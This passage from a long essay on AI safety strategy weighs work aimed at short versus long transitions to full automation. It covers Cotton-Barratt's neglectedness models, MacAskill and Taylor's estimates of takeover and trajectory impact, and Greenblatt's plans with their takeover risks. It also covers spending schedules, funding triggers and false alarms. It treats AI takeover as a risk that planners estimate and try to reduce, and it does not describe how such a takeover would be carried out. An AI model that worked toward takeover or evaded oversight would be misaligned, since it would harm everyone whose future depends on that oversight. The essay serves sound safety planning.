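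With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in total work adds the same chance of success however large the total is, so the date of the deadline no longer matters. The value of a unit of work then depends on the percentage it adds to today's total. If h is the work done on a problem so far, the value of work on S relative to L is p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S). The estimates of h(L)/h(S) ranged from 1 to 10, with a median of 3. Using the median gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

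The models give different answers because they account for future researchers differently. In the direct-work model, decades of later research dilute today's work on the later problem. In the growth model, today's contribution grows along with the field, so only the smaller gap in past work favours the soon problem. The relevance ratio also drops out of the growth model. Together, these changes replace 1.5 × 10 with 3, which makes the answer five times smaller.

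Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. The growth model is probably the less realistic, since attention to a problem can't keep growing exponentially for decades, but it describes recruitment and field-building better than technical experiments. A planner can use both models, favouring the sooner problem for direct research and the later one for work that mainly brings in more people. Work on one problem isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good project on either should take priority over an ordinary project on the other.

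Cotton-Barratt also expected people to neglect the problem of AI arriving soon, for a reason the models didn't include. If that had only a 1% chance of happening, someone who spent twenty years preparing for it would very probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision had been right. The institute's median implied about an 18% chance of human-level AI by 2035, assuming it came within 70 years. Many forecasters now expect full automation well before 2035, so it was fortunate that some people had worked on that case when it looked unlikely.

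### From arrival dates to transition length

Cotton-Barratt modelled when AI would arrive, not how long the transition would then take. The formula still works if S stands for a short transition and L for all longer ones, but the ratios need new values. If the chance of a short transition is 30%, Lifland's figure from "Estimating the length from models of AI improving AI", then p(S)/p(L) is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Assuming today's work is equally relevant to both cases, work focused on short transitions is the better choice if longer ones will receive more than 2.3 times as much work in total.

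That threshold falls to 1.9 if the chance of a short transition is 35%, as in the illustrative odds, and rises to 9 for someone who thinks scarce compute lowers the chance to 10%. If near-sightedness makes today's work 1.5 times as relevant to a short transition as to a long one, the original threshold of 2.3 falls to about 1.6.

Whether the longer cases will receive that much more safety work depends on how much people do during the transition, because the work done beforehand is available in every case. Suppose the world completes 10 units of safety work before full automation and 5 units a year afterwards. A six-month transition then gets 12.5 units and a five-year transition gets 35, which is 2.8 times as many, so short-focused work is narrowly better. If people do only 2 units a year afterwards, the totals are 11 and 20, and long-focused work is better. If a visible threat multiplied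 safety work by hundreds, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess it could, short-focused work would clearly be better.

A planner who relies on that guess should allow for the chance that it is wrong. The formula uses the average of 1/r, which gives more weight to outcomes in which little work gets done. Suppose a short transition will get 15 units of work, and a longer one is equally likely to get 10 or 90. The average of 1/r is then the same as if the longer transition were certain to get 18 units. That is only 1.2 times as many as the short one gets, so long-focused work is the better choice. Using the longer transition's average of 50 units instead, more than three times as many as the short one gets, would seem to favour short-focused work.

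The formula gives the value of the next unit of work, so it doesn't justify moving a whole budget. As money moves towards the short case, that case becomes less neglected. If relevance is equal and each unit helps only one case, the best split leaves each case with a share of the total work equal to its probability. Suppose the short case has a 30% probability and will get 10 units from other people, the longer cases will get 40, and a funder has 20 to add. The short case should end up with 30% of the 70 units, or 21, so the funder should give it 11 and the longer cases 9.

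Lead time has to be considered first. A chip with built-in limits takes at least four years to have an effect, so it has zero relevance to a six-month transition that starts in 2027, however neglected the work is. The formula is useful for comparing projects that could finish in time. Serial research belongs in that comparison only if somebody has already done the earlier steps.

### The value of the future that people save

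In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought pointed out that a world that avoids AI takeover may still end up under a dictator or waste most of what it could have achieved, and that the chance of this could vary from case to case. The 2015 models leave this out because they treat every averted catastrophe as equally valuable.

MacAskill and Taylor split the good that people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact is the increase in that value multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% and a future without takeover is worth 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.004 to the expected value of the future,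 while raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.40 to 0.41 adds 0.007.

They compare three dates for full automation:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and software drives rapid progress. Governments and most industries have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement is in place.
- By the end of 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and the world has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. Progress after automation is probably slower.
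- By the end of 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower still, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives.

For each date, both estimated the chance that a world without AI takeover reaches a nearly best future. They split this chance into four probabilities, each conditional on the world having avoided the problems in the rows above it. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Good enough values are values that would lead to a nearly best future after careful reflection. The last step can fail if people lock in their values too early, or if groups with different values can't strike a bargain.

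| Probability | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
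| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The products for 2045 differ from the published ones, which are 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill. Taylor's four probabilities multiply to 0.157, so her estimate favours 2035 over 2045 by about 75%, not the 93% given in the note.

Taylor and MacAskill both value the future most highly in the 2035 case. The risk of a coup in the United States is highest if automation comes early. If it comes late, China is more likely to lead, and both put the risk of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance at about 50%. Taylor values the future about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill values it about 55% more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.55 points in the 2027 case.

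These percentages depend almost entirely on the third and fourth rows. If those two rows had the same values in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the fourth. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. The table's numbers don't affect the point Forethought thinks is most important, which is that people should consider how good a future without takeover would be, as well as how far they can reduce the risk of takeover.

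The two also differ nearly fivefold on the value of a future without takeover in the 2027 case, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. This affects what to work on, though not which date comes first. If the expected value of a world that avoids takeover is only 4% of the best achievable, there is a great deal to gain from improving that world, even if takeover is quite likely.

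### Different advice for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor also consider how much each person could reduce the risk. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on short timelines. If automation comes in 2027, the field will have too few skilled people and too little time to train more, so those who already know the subject will be unusually valuable. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that this advantage outweighs the 30 to 55% difference in value.

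Money is harder to use quickly. A funder can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028 if the organisations that would need the money don't exist. A later date also allows money to grow, and a slower transition would give funders time to pay for enormous numbers of human-level AI researchers without recruiting or training anyone. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to aim closer to 2035.

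This is similar to the disagreement between Cotton-Barratt's two models. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has grown by about 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in the eight years between the 2027 and 2035 cases. A funder who can grow along with the field therefore loses little by aiming for the later case. But a researcher whose experience is scarce now will have more competition in 2035.

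MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future after takeover has been avoided focus on the longest timelines. Their work pays off only if no takeover happens, which is more likely when society has had longer to prepare. Takeover might still be easier to avoid on short timelines in some ways, because today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values well, which later designs might not. People worried about safety also have unusually close ties to the leading companies now, and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. MacAskill and Taylor could not tell whether people will be able to improve the future more on long or short timelines, so they base their recommendation on the better odds of avoiding takeover.

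Their dates do not translate directly into transition lengths. They give the 2045 case a lower value partly because the late start makes Chinese dominance more likely. A ten-year transition that began in 2027 would start with American companies ahead, and although China might catch up before it ended, governments would have had ten years to agree on safeguards. The low value for 2045 is therefore a poor reason to neglect long transitions. The advice to researchers carries over better, since experienced people would be just as scarce in a short transition.

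### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ord argues for planning around a broad range of dates. In a reply, Greenblatt agrees with much of this but thinks that most people, or at least most skilled people, should still focus on short timelines. He thinks short timelines offer more leverage, and not only because they are neglected. Less will have changed by then, so it is easier to design work that fits the circumstances. Short timelines are also riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher. He also expects people to think better about concrete events in the near future than about abstract ones decades away.

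He also thinks short timelines are fairly likely, and gives about a 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years and 50% within five. In April, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) had raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%. He described these guesses as fairly unstable.

In his reply, Greenblatt says he expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if timelines turn out to be long, but thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if they turn out to be short. If he is right, short-focused work can be the better choice even when probability times leverage is somewhat lower for short timelines.

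Suppose the short case has a 30% chance and a leverage of 2, and the longer cases have a 70% chance and a leverage of 1. If each kind of work helps only in the case it targets, short-focused work is worth 0.6 and long-focused work 0.7. Now suppose short-focused work has half the value of long-focused work in the longer cases, while long-focused work has only a tenth of the value of short-focused work in the short case. Short-focused work is then worth 0.95 and long-focused work 0.76, so the ranking reverses. If both fractions were 30%, long-focused work would still win, by 0.88 to 0.81.

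The table applies this test to projects from earlier sections. The last column is a rough judgement based on each project's lead time and how quickly it goes out of date.

| Project | Best suited to | Use in the other case |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at finding planted faults in models | Short | High, because people can repeat it with each new model |
| Legal access for evaluators inside companies | Short | High, because it survives changes in technology |
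| Detailed safety plans built on today's techniques | Short | Low once the techniques change |
| Export controls on chips | Short | Possibly negative, because China has time and reason to build its own supply |
| Public warnings that superintelligence is imminent | Short | Possibly negative, if it doesn't come |
| Small teams doing serial interpretability research | Long | Moderate, because they may produce usable tools on the way |
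| Training students and founding new fields | Long | Low, apart from a few early graduates |
| Chips with built-in limits | Long | None if the short transition starts soon |

Greenblatt's claim holds up well for testing and legal access. It is weaker for plans tied to current technology, and it fails for measures that do harm in a longer transition. He accepts that people working on short timelines should think about such harms, but thinks they are usually small. Export controls may be a large exception. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that people who warn too confidently that AI is coming soon might find it harder to get attention later, when the danger is greater. He thought they could guard against this, presumably by stating their uncertainty plainly.

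A stronger objection is that believing in short timelines can itself do damage. One reader of Greenblatt's reply complained that Anthropic and other companies justify advancing AI by arguing that it is coming soon anyway and that careful people should lead. Greenblatt was advising people who work on safety, not the companies' strategists, but planners should still be suspicious of any project that prepares for a short transition by making one more likely.

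The ability to change course later also favours short-focused work. Delaney notes that someone who prepares for short timelines can switch if progress turns out slow, whereas someone who prepares for long ones may have no time to switch. This applies less to community-building and other work that has to be done in sequence, since nobody can rush it at the end. Delaney leans towards planning for about the date by which, on one's own forecast, there is a 30% chance that advanced AI has arrived. Even people who agree on the forecast should specialise. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, while a high-school student can contribute little unless timelines are longer.

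Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of the work should go towards making the future better, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He rejects both claims but is very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor accept that such work has more leverage on long timelines, so much of the disagreement is about what people can achieve beyond preventing takeover.

### Whether the shortest cases are hopeless

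Someone who thinks a short transition would almost certainly end in disaster may prefer to plan for cases where success is more likely. Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, reasoned this way about arrival dates. He gave a 70% chance that AI far more powerful than human civilisation would arrive within 20 years. But he thought that in over 80% of the worlds where people succeed in aligning it, they first gain more than five extra years, through an agreement to wait or with the help of a limited AI. He therefore planned for a date about 30 years away. He still saw the work as urgent, because most of that time would exist only if people secured it.

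Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as if the one card that could save you will come. This makes sense if no other card helps. But a commenter on *When you plan according to your AI timelines* objected that planning only for worlds that survive gives the most weight to the worlds that need the least help. One could just as well plan only for the worlds that fail, since those needed more work.

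The commenter proposed weighting each case by its probability times q(1 − q), where q is the risk of disaster in that case. This follows if each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The value of q(1 − q) peaks at 0.25 when the risk is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and to about 0.01 at 99%. Effort is worth little when disaster is nearly certain or nearly impossible, just as a vote matters little in a lopsided election.

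The next table applies this to the illustrative odds of 35%, 30% and 35% for short, medium and long transitions. The takeover risks are invented to represent three outlooks.

| Outlook | Takeover risk (short, medium, long) | Share of weight (short, medium, long) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly hopeful | 40%, 15%, 5% | 60%, 28%, 12% |
| Worried | 90%, 50%, 10% | 23%, 54%, 23% |
| Very pessimistic | 99%, 80%, 50% | 2%, 35%, 63% |

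People with the same forecast of the transition's length can therefore reach opposite conclusions about where to work. Those who are fairly hopeful have reason to focus on short transitions, where they see most of the danger but think success is still possible. Those who are very pessimistic have good reason to put most of their effort into long transitions. Those in between, who are worried but not very pessimistic, should give most weight to medium-length transitions, which people tend to overlook when they debate short against long.

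How neglected each case is can change these results. If each doubling of total work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, the weight also has to be divided by r, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. In the bottom row, a unit of effort has about 25 times as much effect in the long case as in the short one, so even the very pessimistic should prefer the short case if long transitions will get more than 25 times as much work. That would be a large increase, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that the increase would be several hundredfold.

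In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt argued that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds. He said it was reasonable to work on desperate ones "because that's where a lot of the risk lives". A lot of the risk does lie there, but that does not establish that work on those worlds reduces it, as Greenblatt's own five plans illustrate. Charbel Raphael posted a table giving each plan a probability and a takeover risk, and the last column below applies the q(1 − q) rule to that table.

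| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Share of total risk | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 3% | 6% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 53% | 57% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 29% | 14% |

Plan E, in which hardly anyone with power wants to spend effort on safety, accounts for 29% of the risk but only 14% of the weight. Plans C and D together get 78% of the weight, and Greenblatt also recommends concentrating on those two. Both are desperate by ordinary standards, since they allow at most months for safety work. So a short transition can be very dangerous and still be worth preparing for, as long as disaster is far from certain.

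Few people have good grounds for a figure like 99%, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks the risk in the short case is equally likely to be 99% or 60% should average the leverage at those two figures, not the figures themselves. The average is about 0.125, half the maximum, because work on the short case is worthwhile if the lower figure is right. People who remain convinced that a short transition is hopeless can still help by trying to prevent one, as discussed in "Deciding whether to lengthen the transition".

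## Scheduling money and work when the length is unknown

A planner who knows which cases deserve the most effort must still decide when to make that effort. Toby Ord addresses this problem in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that has doubled the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He chose this milestone because most plans need to produce results before it. Since he places it somewhere on the way to superintelligence, the forecast covers the wait for the transition and at least part of the transition.

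### Why a single date misleads

Ord illustrates the problem using Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Divided by US presidential term, the forecast gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

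Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier, so a plan built around his old median would already need revising. Naming a year can also hurt a forecaster's credibility. Ord thinks most people take the year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, and he worries that they will dismiss warnings about AI if 2027 passes uneventfully.

Ord's example of a slow project is a book that takes five years to have its effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it keeps half. Either loss is small compared with the differences in impact between projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from summer 2026, Ord points out that a slow project may have ten times the impact of a quick one, in which case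 it would still be worth five to eight times as much after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

Ord accepts in the same interview that quick work may also do more good if AI comes early, so the comparison depends on more than whether the book would be too late. Suppose a quick project is worth 5 if AI arrives within five years, when few people have prepared, and 1 if it arrives later, while the book is worth nothing in the early case. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the project is worth 1.8 on average, and the book has to be worth more than 2.25 in the later case to beat it. With a 50% chance, the book has to be worth more than 6. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

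### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, Ord asked what makes labour more valuable early or late. Limited foresight favours waiting, since a researcher who starts now may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. But some work benefits from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the field has reached the people who are easiest to persuade.

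He thought specific research done at the time might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much value. He therefore recommended more work on growth and direction over the following decade, and more direct research on particular risks after that. Money, political influence and skilled people also hold their value well, because they can go to whatever problem turns out to matter.

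That decade has passed, and many forecasters now expect full automation within five years, whereas surveys of experts when Ord wrote put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Someone who applies his reasoning today should put more into direct research than he advised in 2014, because new recruits will have fewer years to make up for the effort of finding and training them. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's argument for always doing some direct work, in case the danger comes early.

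### An invented allocation

Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort to divide among short, medium and long transitions, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Other people will put 5 units into the short case, 25 into the medium and 70 into the long. These numbers are invented. Each unit helps in only one case, and returns are logarithmic, as in "Weighing short transitions against long ones".

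There will be 200 units in all. Dividing them in proportion to probability would give the short, medium and long cases 60, 80 and 60 units. But the long case already has 70 units, which the planner can't take away, so the planner should add nothing to it. The short and medium cases then share the remaining 130 units in the ratio 3 to 4, which gives them 55.7 and 74.3. Other people provide part of those totals, so the planner should spend about 51 units on the short case and 49 on the medium case.

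The table compares this split with simpler rules. The gain is the expected increase in the logarithm of total work, which under these assumptions is proportional to the added chance of success.

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long | Gain, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 51 | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| In proportion to probability | 30 | 40 | 30 | 93% |
| Everything on the short case | 100 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
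| Everything on the most likely case | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56% |
| Everything on the long case | 0 | 0 | 100 | 23% |

The exact split of money across the possible lengths matters little, because a roughly right split achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Planning only for the most likely length loses almost half of it.

A small donor with only 10 units should instead put them all into the short case, because each unit adds more there than elsewhere until that case has almost 19 units. But if ten such donors did this without consulting each other, they would put all 100 units into the short case and lose a fifth of the possible gain. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Ord wants the safety community to make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise in the one that suits them. That requires donors to know what the others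 are funding.

Some work, such as securing legal access for evaluators, helps in every case, but usually less in each case than work designed for it. The next table shows how the best split depends on how much a unit of this general work achieves relative to a unit of specialised work.

| Value of general work in each case | General | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of specialised work | 0 | 51 | 49 | 0 |
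| 40% | 72 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General work becomes worth funding when it is about 36% as effective in each case as work specialised for that case. At 50%, two general units help the short and medium cases as much as one specialised unit for each, and also help the long case, so the planner should fund only general work. In practice, good general projects would run out long before the money did. Still, a project that is fairly good in every case can deserve funding even if it isn't very good in any of them.

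Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies a similar idea to research. It argues that because the timeline is uncertain, developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place if AGI came soon. A company would keep a usable set of safeguards ready and improve them for as long as it had time.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

After dividing money between cases, a funder must still decide how fast to spend it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can save money or spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, through personal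 contacts or policy.

Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. Spending has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's budget adds only 23% to the growth of research and 15% to the growth of influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in less than three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

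The table gives approximate yearly spending for the rest of the 2020s, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The earlier AGI arrives, the faster a funder should spend, however hard the safety problem is. A harder problem is a reason to spend more at once if AGI is near, but if AGI is far away, it is a reason to save until the funder can reach the level of spending where each extra dollar helps most.

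Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule they found was 39% better than spending a constant 4%. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, it was less than 2% better. So the timing of spending matters much more if AGI is close than if it is distant and the problem is hard.

The high rates depend on confident inputs, and Cook's inputs were guesses. He wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. When he later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best choice was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. A rate of 35% therefore makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that AGI is near and that the problem is hard.

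The model can also include a warning period, in which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the money over a final six months improved the result by 36% compared with having no warning. Spending 20% over a final year improved it by 56%. These are relative gains, so a 36% improvement would turn a 20% chance of success into about 27%.

### Why Dickens's rates are lower

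Michael Dickens's model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, produces much lower spending rates. Its donors don't know when AGI will arrive or how much safety research will be enough. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on that research and invest the rest. With a median arrival date around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. With a median a century away, the best rate is zero for the first fifty years.

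Most of the difference comes from what each model assumes money is worth after AGI. In Dickens's model, donors who survive can spend what they have left on other good causes, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing for unspent money. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave unspent money no value, and the best spending rates were far higher, in some conditions using up the whole budget at a certain point. Dickens also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Without that assumption, waiting is riskier, because a funder who has saved too long can't make up for it by spending heavily in one year.

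Cook and Corlouer's assumption about leftover money is a better fit for a foundation whose only aim is AI safety. Dickens's assumption suits a foundation that would otherwise fund global health, provided that charitable money still matters in a world with AGI.

Neither schedule can be used to decide when a researcher should work, since nobody can save a year of labour for later. Replying to a reader, Dickens suggested treating recruitment and training as the equivalent of investing. With a median arrival date of 2050 and a 20% annual return on recruitment, the best plan under the model was then to do nothing but recruit until 2050. This plan is an extreme form of Ord's 2014 advice, and it would be disastrous if AGI came in 2028.

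### What has changed since 2022

Less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their model, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, accounted for $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they had counted as the effective altruism community's wealth. They had used that total to estimate that the community's money was growing by 21% a year, but without his share, growth since 2015 would have been only 6 or 7% a year. The collapse also showed that savings can be lost before anyone spends them, a risk that the main versions of both models leave out.

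Funders now spend much more on AI risk. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), spent about $80 million in 2021. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It has also cut the number of people who must approve a grant, and in one case approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different timelines.

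Coefficient Giving says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. Calculating a better spending rate doesn't much help a funder that can't find or assess enough good projects. Such a funder should make hiring people who can do this one of its first expenses. New organisations also need time to recruit before they can use large grants well.

Many donors expect large new donations from people who became rich at AI companies. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman argued that donations would probably do much more good in the next few months than in a few years. He acknowledged that Anthropic's staff might mainly want to fund other things. Suppose a donor's investments grow by 20% a year and other funding triples in two years. Waiting two years turns $1 into $1.44, but if returns are logarithmic, each dollar then does a third as much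 good, so giving now is worth about twice as much.

One reason to hold some money back is that a later dollar might buy far more safety research if AI becomes able to do most of it. But a short transition could leave only weeks to buy that research, and people would still have to check the results. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. The argument is more convincing for grants that build up an organisation, which can change its projects later, than for a large programme tied to one of today's techniques. A foundation could spend most of its money on building up organisations now and keep a reserve to release when it sees agreed signs of danger.

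### How to write a trigger

Ord compares a government facing uncertain AI timelines to a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, while others think it won't erupt for ten. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan ready to use at the first signs of an eruption. It should also start on the earthworks, in case it has ten years. The evacuation plan depends on a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off a prepared action.

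"When AGI arrives" would be a poor trigger because people would probably still be disagreeing about whether it had arrived when they needed to act. They already disagree about whether current models count as AGI. Ord likens AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear shape from the valley but no clear edge for hikers walking into it. A usable trigger specifies a measurement, a threshold, the person who decides, and what happens next.

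A foundation might write a rule that its director will release $50 million within two weeks if an outside evaluator finds that a leading company's models are improving three times as fast as they were before October 2025. The money would go to ten organisations the foundation has already chosen, for six months of work they have already planned. Funding would then stop unless the board renewed it. The rule could use a measurement other than the pace of improvement, such as those listed in "Checking the estimate against measurements and forecasters".

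The threshold has to leave enough time for the action. If an evaluation takes eleven weeks, as METR's review of Anthropic did, the decision takes two and the organisations need eight to get started, the work begins after 21 weeks. That leaves only five weeks of a six-month transition. The trigger therefore has to fire before full automation, or the foundation has to pay for continuous measurement instead of occasional reviews.

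With an early threshold, safety researchers will have weaker AI to help them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a developer should pause for a year and move its research compute to safety. Pausing later makes the research more productive and gives its findings less time to go out of date, but findings from an earlier pause protect more of the development that follows. In the model, starting the pause at the Automated Coder cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the results are evidence against a trigger that waits for superhuman researchers.

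### What to prepare behind it

A reserve only helps if the funder can spend it in time. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder could use only about a tenth of its money during a six-month warning. Some of the money would be tied up in investments, transfers would take time, and the funder might doubt that the warning was real. They also expected panic, and thought AI companies might become less willing to listen to outsiders or let them do research.

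Under their guesses about this period, doubling the money spent on research during the warning raises that research's output by only about 4%, while doubling the stock of earlier research raises it by 23%. The warning is valuable in their model, but much of its value depends on what the funder has already built. A warning period also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though one might expect the chance to spend later to lower it.

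A foundation should therefore choose recipients and sign conditional contracts before the trigger fires, and keep enough of the reserve in cash. The recipients can reserve computing time and name the staff who will move to the new work. A government can draft its orders and decide who will sign them. Each group should rehearse, because a plan expected to take two weeks may take two months if the only person who can approve a transfer is away.

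### False alarms and late signals

Suppose the chance of a short transition is 35%, and a signal appears in 80% of short transitions and 20% of longer ones. Seeing the signal raises the chance to 68%. That is enough to justify moving money into cash or calling in extra reviewers, but perhaps not enough to ask a government to shut down data centres. Seeing two independent signals of this quality would raise the chance to 90%. But both would appear in only 64% of short transitions, so a planner who required both would miss more of them. Two measurements from the same company's data are also unlikely to be independent.

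Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A trigger with a 5% chance of firing wrongly at each quarterly check has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in three years. After that, people may ignore the next alarm or quietly raise the threshold. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out false alarms, which makes a warning look more valuable than it is. One remedy is to act in stages, taking cheap, reversible steps at a low threshold and expensive ones only when the evidence is stronger. The planner should also tell everyone involved how many false alarms to expect.

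A late signal is worse, because no response can recover the lost time. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders learn of it, and may have reasons to withhold the data that would set off an alarm. A trigger can allow for this by counting missing information as a warning, so that the first stage also begins if a company stops publishing its pace of progress or turns evaluators away for a quarter. Some preparations take so long that no plausible signal would come early enough, so planners should start them now.

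### Expected impact and regret

All the calculations so far maximise expected impact, which weights each outcome by its probability. When the probabilities are guesses, some planners prefer minimax regret, which doesn't use them. They measure how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each case, then choose the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest.

In the invented allocation, this rule gives about 47 units to the short case, 38 to the medium case and 15 to the long one. Each case then has half the total work it would have had if the planner had known the transition's length and spent everything on that case. The plan achieves 98% of the best expected gain, so the choice of rule matters little here. But the rule would still give 15 units to long transitions if their probability were only 1%, and a planner with good evidence against a case should not have to fund it.

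*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a related argument, that decision-makers should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. It warns that this reasoning can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. A catastrophe is so much worse than a wasted budget that the largest possible regret always comes from preparing too little. Judging spending by its expected impact avoids this problem, because it depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, and that amount falls as the easy precautions run out.

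Ord thinks the fear of a more personal kind of regret steers people away from slow projects more than it should. An author who was three and a half years into a book when transformative AI arrived would feel like a "chump". People can picture the finished manuscript that nobody needs, but they seldom picture the book they never wrote or the readers it would have persuaded. A plan with a 20% chance of failure can be the right choice even if it ends up failing.

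In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin brings up Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, whose team is looking for a different way to build AI with much stronger assurance that it is safe. If AI companies automate their own research next year, the project will probably look irrelevant. But governments may consider a treaty to delay superintelligence, and Ord thinks they would be more willing to sign it if they could already see a safer way to get the same benefits.

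## Deciding whether to lengthen the transition

Planners usually have to predict the length of the transition, but governments and AI companies can also change it. Proposals from 2026 range from a ten-year delay under an international agreement to a two-week wait after each new model.

### Plan A

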